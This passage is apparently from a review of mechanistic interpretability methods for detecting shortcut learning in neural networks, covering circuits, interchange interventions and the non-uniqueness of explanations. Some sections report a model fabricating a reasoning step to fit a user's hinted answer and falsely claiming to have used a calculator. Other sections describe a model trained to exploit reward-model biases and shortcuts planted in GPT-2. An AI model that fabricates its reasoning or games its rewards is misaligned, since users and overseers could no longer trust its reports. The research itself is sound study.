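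In one test, a network had to detect when the objects were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. The search matched the network, with 100% accuracy, to an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair. The best match using groups of whole neurons reached 73%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores were measured on the same swaps used to train the search, so they don't show how well the match holds for new ones.

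A powerful search can also find matches in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on random networks that performed the task at chance. The accuracy of the matches stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Random networks of the same size as the trained network are therefore a useful comparison.

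How much a high score establishes also depends on the hypothesis being tested. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The hypothesis that a layer holds the total was perfectly accurate at all 12 layers, including early ones where the network hadn't yet added anything. If the swapped subspace carries all three numbers, the network gives the answer for the source input. Hypotheses about partial sums are more informative, but they were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the hypothesized algorithm vary with the input, and report how many inputs it explains along with its accuracy.

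Even a specific hypothesis can misdescribe what a location stores. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that seemed, with 100% accuracy, to store whether one word implies the other. A second search split this subspace into a part for each word with 97% to 98% accuracy, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. It could still have worked out the relation later or looked it up in a memorised list. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same kind of split was no more accurate than chance, which is better evidence that the network had computed whether the objects were equal.

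When researchers use interchange interventions to detect shortcuts, the choice of inputs matters as much as the score. Like tests of behaviour, these swaps can distinguish a value that tracks the wall from one that tracks the switches only if the wall and the switches point to different answers in some of the photographs. Researchers therefore still need to suspect the shortcut so that they can include such photographs.

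### Five ways to evaluate a claim about internals

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating such claims on five dimensions.

Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions. Checking it can expose false alarms about shortcuts, such as an attribution map that highlights a hospital tag the model doesn't use.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components explain. It is the most relevant dimension for an unnoticed shortcut, which would be in the unexplained part. But one proposed measure can miss such a shortcut. This measure, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which removing the component has more than some minimum effect. In the lamp detector, removing the switch value changes the score from 3 to 2 or from −3 to −2 in every ordinary photograph. With a minimum of 0.5, the switch value has 100% coverage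 even though the wall contributes twice as much to the score.

A finding is stable if it survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a rewording of the input. An unstable finding is poor evidence for any mechanism. Stability doesn't rule out a shortcut, though, because training can favour the same shortcut every time.

Causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Specificity is a component's effect on the target behaviour as a share of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. A shortcut can score highly on necessity and sufficiency because the network does use it, but specificity may help reveal it. A component that detects the hospital would probably affect the diagnosis of many diseases, while one that detects pneumonia should mostly affect the diagnosis of pneumonia. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing each result with those for random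 components of the same size.

An explanation is human-interpretable if it helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs, or find and fix its errors. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in user studies, and most of the explanations did poorly. A better test for shortcuts would be to have people predict the model's answers when the core feature and the suspected shortcut imply different answers. Someone who knows only about the lamp detector's switches would predict "off" for the sunlit photograph, and the detector's answer of "on" would show that the explanation was incomplete.

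## What internal studies have found in trained models

A planted shortcut is a good first subject for these methods because the researchers know what the model relies on and only have to find out how. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two others, using one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

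With the original names, the model classified 84% of the positive test reviews and 70% of the negative ones correctly. Accuracy fell to 54% on positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor's name and to 33% on negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

### From an actor's name to a verdict

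GPT-2 splits text into tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers update each token's list separately, while its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to each token before it, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The model computes its answer from the last token's activations.

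Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the components that handle the name, using a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the copied value. They compared 200 positive reviews containing the "negative" actor's name with the same reviews containing a random name. Most of the direct effect on the answer came from one attention head in layer 11, with smaller contributions from two heads in layer 10. The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names, and the information it copied from the planted name favoured "negative". Earlier MLP layers, especially the first, produced that information from the name.

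GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the verdict that the heads pick up at the name can't depend on anything after it. This verdict doesn't determine the answer alone, since the last token also receives information from the other words, and the model still got about half of these reviews right.

To test whether this route alone could produce the shortcut's effect, the researchers ran reviews with a random name and copied in only the activations along the route from the run with the planted name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. The rest of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network.

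Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points with the heads on and 6 with them off. Switching off the heads changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. Accuracy on positive reviews with the "negative" name recovered almost completely, but accuracy on negative reviews with the "positive" name was still 11 points lower than with the original names, possibly because the researchers had located the heads using the "negative" name. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for ones that are switched off.

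They then turned the finding into an attribution method, which scores each word by how much label information such heads take from it. On reviews without planted names, the method picked out ratings such as "4/10", a shortcut other researchers had already found in this dataset. But it can mislead when a model isn't using a shortcut. If the model combines information from the whole sentence at the full stop, the method will give the full stop a high score.

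### Removing unwanted features

Attention heads and neurons often have several functions, so switching one off can also damage useful behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore built circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features a classifier uses and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's profession from a text and relies partly on their gender. The person using SHIFT would remove features that respond to feminine pronouns. SHIFT improved how well the classifier generalised, but it depends on someone recognising which features are irrelevant.

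Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced that judgement with labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before an image classifier's last layer. Using a small set of images labelled for whether the shortcut was present, they measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the shortcut, then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero. They did not change the classifier's weights.

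One of their datasets, ISIC, contains photographs of skin tumours. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network can learn that a bandage means "benign". The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of images, using 25 labelled images from each of four groups. The last column is for retraining the last layer, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested on Waterbirds.

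| Dataset and network | Original | Features removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Compared with retraining the last layer, removing features worked best when labels were scarce. With 200 labelled images per group on ISIC, retraining nearly matched removal with ResNet50 and outperformed it with AlexNet. Removal also worked with labels from only one class. On ISIC with ResNet50, it reached 74.3% using 25 benign images with bandages and 25 without.

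The much weaker results for AlexNet suggest that the autoencoder did not separate the shortcut from the core features equally well in both networks. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks only partly separate shortcut features from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture. It's also unclear how precisely the method selects features to remove. Ahsan and colleagues report that accuracy rose sharply as they removed the first features, then stayed level until they had removed over 70% of the features. A comparison with random sets of features would show how much the ranking matters.

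### An exact algorithm for clock arithmetic

In a few small networks, researchers have recovered nearly the whole computation. The best-known example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same general type as GPT-2, that learned to add on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

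On a 12-hour clock, its method for 10 + 3 would go like this:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, described by the cosine and sine of its angle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at A = 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The 3 is at B = 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Combine the two points using the standard formulas for adding angles:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
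   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
   This is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably, so the network uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way round the others. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 on the first circle. But if the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

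Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations, then tested the algorithm by intervening. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

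The study also tracked the algorithm as it developed. By about the 1,400th pass through the training data, the network had memorised the training answers, which is overfitting rather than a shortcut. The trigonometric algorithm grew over the next 8,000 passes, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only when a penalty on large weights later removed the memorised answers. Examining the internals could therefore detect the better rule before a test could. But the researchers' measure of progress relied on the five frequencies, which they knew from analysing the finished network.

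### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and found that some used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the algorithm described above the Clock. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles.

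On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies toward 3 o'clock, as does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on this clock, lies toward 9 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore get the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles solves the problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

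The two algorithms give an answer c different scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when the two numbers are equal and shrinks to 0 as they approach opposite sides of the circle. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in one network's output scores, while the Clock formula accounted for 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a partial success.

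Unlike a standard network, this one gave every token the same attention weight. Zhong and colleagues could move a network from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how much of the normal attention it kept, and some networks seemed to mix the two. Many used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in their main experiments arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the study left most of these unexplained.

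McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles a theorem about remainders. If a number on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it can only be 7. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets. They find that neurons in both kinds of network respond to sets like these, though the sets have no sharp boundaries when the size of the clock is a prime number such as 59. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

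Neither algorithm is a shortcut on this task, because both give the right answer for every pair. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to reuse the internal value that represents the sum, because in a Pizza network this value is close to zero on any circle where the two numbers are almost opposite each other.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four general language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, solve short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to compute most answers correctly.

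The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. Some respond when the first number is even, for example, and others when the result is in a certain range. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. The right answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise its score at once.

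As an invented example, suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Switching off neurons for several patterns that matched a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number for patterns that didn't match.

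On the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than on the problems it solved. The failed problems had slightly more matching neurons, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. It differs from a shortcut like the actor's name because the partial rules describe real properties of the right answer. The result of 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180, whatever data the model trained on. But the method isn't a robust algorithm, since nothing guarantees that the rules single out the right number. The researchers also chose the categories of pattern by eye, so other people might group the same neurons differently. These models process a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

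Later work on a larger model found partial rules that fit together more neatly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so a few partial rules can together work almost like an algorithm.

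The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of publication, which follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The feature is unlikely to be a memorised answer to particular sums, because the model uses it in such different settings. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

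### A step through Texas

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial product, unlike most models in such studies. To trace its reasoning, they trained a stand-in for its MLP layers with 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and the connections between them. They then tested the graph's predictions by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

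To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly, the kind of association that the questions in SOCRATES were filtered to exclude. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The interventions supported this account. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

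This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. But the graph also contained the shortcut, in the form of direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers set features to values well outside their usual range. They suppressed features by making their values negative, and some replacements, such as places that aren't US states, had to be activated especially strongly.

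### An answer worked out backwards

In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it can't work out such a cosine directly. The prompt included a hint that the user had done the calculation by hand and got 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer of 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one. By contrast, when asked for the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root of 64 and got the right answer whatever answer was suggested.

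Experiments with planted hints can show that a hint changed a model's answer. Here the researchers could also see how the model had constructed a false step to fit the hint. They couldn't see why the model used the hint, because their method takes the attention heads' weights as given. In a version without a hint, the model said that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method may have missed one.

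They applied the same tools to a model that another team had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One feature represented the idea of these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias feature and related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. For another bias, towards putting chocolate in recipes, the strongest pathways didn't involve these features, so removing the general tendency would have left this habit partly in place.

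### How often the methods find an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these, the graphs show only a small part of what the model does.

This limits what an unsuccessful search can prove. Suppose a method detects one in four shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If someone starts out thinking a shortcut is 50% likely, a search that finds nothing should lower that probability only to 43%. Similarly, if Lindsey and colleagues' method found nothing wrong with a model, they would count this as only modest evidence that the model wasn't dangerous.

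In most of these studies, the researchers also knew beforehand what they might find. They had planted the actors' names and had labels for the bandages and backgrounds. They chose the Dallas prompt because it had two obvious candidate explanations, and they had a clear guess about the cosine before they drew the graph. Modular addition is a partial exception, since nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before researchers found it in a network. But researchers can run a small network on every possible pair of numbers and compare its internals with well-understood mathematics, and they can do neither with a network that reads X-rays.

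Some methods need less prior knowledge. Marks and colleagues built a system that groups similar behaviours in a language model and produces a circuit for each group, without anyone choosing the behaviours. It produced thousands of circuits, though a person would still have to decide which contain a shortcut. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. To find out, one team could plant shortcuts and another could search for them without knowing what they are, much as Adebayo and colleagues did in their user studies.

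## Why an internal explanation may not be the only one that fits

More than one explanation of a network's internals can pass every test. To find out how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the possible explanations. Their main example in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is a network that learned exclusive-or, the rule in the lamp example. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

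### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

One of the two ways researchers usually explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers, then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that got every answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that its activation could represent.

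The other way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network with interchange interventions. Many algorithms compute exclusive-or. One checks that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. Another checks whether only the left switch is up or only the right one is. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on this network and searched for all the groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results.

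| Question | What passed the test |
|---|---|
| Which circuit gives the right answers? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm matches the network? | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 places, counting both algorithms |

The circuits and their readings account for 45,543 explanations, and the two algorithms add another 159. Some of the differences between them are harmless. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding an idle variable to an explanation doesn't make it less accurate. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. The count also excludes readings in which several neurons together represent one gate.

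The researchers then trained more networks on various logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding more than four gates made no further clear difference.

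Exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests have few cases to use. To check a richer task, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

### A map that does the network's work

An interchange intervention needs a map that specifies where the network holds each variable of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions.

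For example, suppose one layer in a version of the lamp detector holds three numbers: the switch positions a and b, and w, which is 1 if the wall is bright and 0 if it is dark. The network ignores a and b and answers "on" when w = 1. This shortcut works in ordinary photographs, where the wall is bright exactly when the lamp is on.

We can also describe the same layer by a, b and a new number, r. The number r is 0 if the wall agrees with the switches (bright when a ≠ b, dark when a = b) and 1 otherwise. This description loses no information, because we can work out w from a, b and r. In ordinary photographs, r is always 0.

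Researchers who suspect that the network compares the switches could test this as follows:

1. They run the network on a photograph with both switches down, so a = 0, b = 0 and r = 0.
2. They copy b = 1 from another photograph, which gives a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0.
3. They translate this back into the layer's own numbers. Since r = 0, the wall has to agree with the switches, so w becomes 1.
4. The network answers "on", as the hypothesis predicts.

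Every swap between ordinary photographs works this way, so the hypothesis scores 100% on a network that never uses the switches. The map makes the comparison and passes the result to the network through w. The altered activations look normal because some ordinary photograph also produces each of them.

The general theorem relies on the same trick and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
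- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Because each layer has a different activation for every input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables from any activation. After a swap, it can output an activation that makes the model give whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

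The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of reversible neural networks. They began with the task of comparing two pairs of objects, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test distributed alignment search. With linear maps, the algorithm matched the network's third layer much worse than its first. With the more flexible maps, it matched all three layers almost perfectly. The apparent evidence about where the network makes its comparisons therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks.

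They also studied language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. The flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

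The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names they hadn't been trained on. Testing on new names is therefore a useful way to detect maps that have memorised their data. This check wouldn't detect the map in the lamp example, which follows a general rule and works for any ordinary photograph.

### What a linear map can and cannot rule out

A linear map can't succeed in the lamp example. The wall is dark in a photograph with both switches down and in one with both up. Copying b from either photograph into the other should change the answer to "on", so w has to rise both times. But with a linear map, the two swaps change w by equal and opposite amounts, so at least one fails.

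Restricting the search to linear maps is useful if the network encodes its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the search can miss a variable that the network uses. For instance, if a neuron takes the value 1 when a switch is down and either 0 or 2 when it is up, no linear function of that neuron can separate the two positions.

Researchers disagree about how common such encodings are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly and uses causally, though there were examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and conclude that the choice of map must depend on the case.

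Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some link unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about two people. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits used 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

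They also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who removed connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The two larger circuits may be less independent than they seem. Without the first circuit's connections, the model scored 46%, about chance, even though it still contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the connections the two circuits share are essential, or some of the remaining connections interfere.

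Circuits that share few connections can still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by having five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the next word should be D. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. When they repeated the search three times in the largest model with words of similar frequency, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits.

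Each circuit nevertheless did about as well on data from another search as on its own. For example, connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words also improved performance on common words. Across the models, connections that appeared in only one group's circuit helped other groups of words 81% to 97% as much as their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of performance.

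To check that the method behind these results could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on the first token. The method found circuits whose distinctive connections didn't help on the other kind of problem. So counting circuits can greatly overstate how many different mechanisms fit the evidence. The study could have missed very small differences, though, and it didn't look for differences within a single component.

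*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. It found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

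### Several mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite mistake is to find a single circuit when the model uses several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so its scores did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

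This can also happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as the same question asked about different positions in a list. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

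Most methods for finding circuits score each connection by its average effect over all examples, which makes rare mechanisms easy to miss. Suppose a connection that carries a shortcut has an effect of 1 on 1% of examples and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.01, so it ranks below a connection with an effect of 0.05 on every example. A method that keeps only the highest-ranked connections could drop the shortcut.

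Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. For subtler differences, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often try to make a network easier to understand by simplifying it and explaining the simpler version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on small transformers they trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The second attention layer learned to find the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing lists of numbers for different positions.

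The researchers reduced these lists to four dimensions, chosen to keep as much of the variation in the training data as possible. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified model gave almost exactly the same answers as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost details needed for the new patterns.

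Another simplification made the layer attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to continue Java code. They simplified one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. The simplified model matched the original's answer on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar programming language.

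Whether a simplification keeps a feature depends partly on how strongly the network represents it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) kept only the two directions in which a network's activations varied most. The network could still detect an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. Simplifying a network this way would probably preserve a common shortcut that is easy to detect, but might drop the core feature. It could also drop a rare shortcut, because a rare shortcut adds little variation overall.

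The same applies to whatever an explanation leaves out. In the film reviews studied by Eshuijs and colleagues, the planted actors' names appeared in about 0.3% of the training examples. An explanation that ignored the names but was right about every other review would agree with the model at least 99.7% of the time. Looking at the reviews on which the two disagree would help, since the names would stand out there. But if none of the test reviews contained a planted name, the explanation and the model would agree on all of them.

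### Does non-uniqueness defeat mechanistic confidence?

Suppose two explanations of a network fit all the evidence, but in one the network uses the intended rule and in the other it uses a shortcut. Then the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the network uses the intended rule. Several explanations can fit without creating this problem, though, if they all imply the same answer about whether the network uses a shortcut.

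The explanations of the exclusive-or network disagree about which gates it uses and where they are. But its only inputs were the two digits, and it couldn't get every answer right from one of them, so all the explanations have it combine both. An engineer doesn't need to know which version of exclusive-or a lamp detector computes to find out whether it uses the switches. The version matters only if the engineer wants to reuse the detector's internal values.

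In the detector that relies on the wall, the two explanations do disagree about the shortcut, so further interventions can settle which is right. If the network compared the switches, changing r while keeping a and b fixed would not affect the answer, but it reverses the answer every time. This fits the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that researchers should justify leaving a component out of an explanation by showing that it has no causal role.

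*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and answers 1 if either of them is 1. Neuron A alone reproduces every answer, and so does B, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if researchers set A to 0 when the input is 1, the full network still answers 1 because of B, while a circuit with only A would answer 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, which leaves only the correct explanation, the one that includes both neurons.

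Some researchers argue that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this view for sparse autoencoders, whose features can be useful even if they aren't the model's real concepts. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either.

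That reply works when the explanations agree about all the conditions that matter. The two explanations of the lamp detector agree about ordinary photographs but disagree about sunlit ones, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified models also went wrong outside familiar data. People want to understand a model's mechanism mainly so they can be confident about inputs that nobody has tried, so successful predictions on ordinary data aren't enough. An explanation deserves more trust if it correctly predicts how the model behaves under new conditions, including its mistakes.

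Researchers can also combine several tests, such as comparing an explanation's match with the best match on an untrained network, trying the explanation on new names, and changing the parts it leaves out. If a false explanation has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But tests that miss the same errors aren't independent. If all three only compare answers on ordinary photographs, an explanation that confuses the wall with the switches can pass them all.

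### The comparison with wrong groundings

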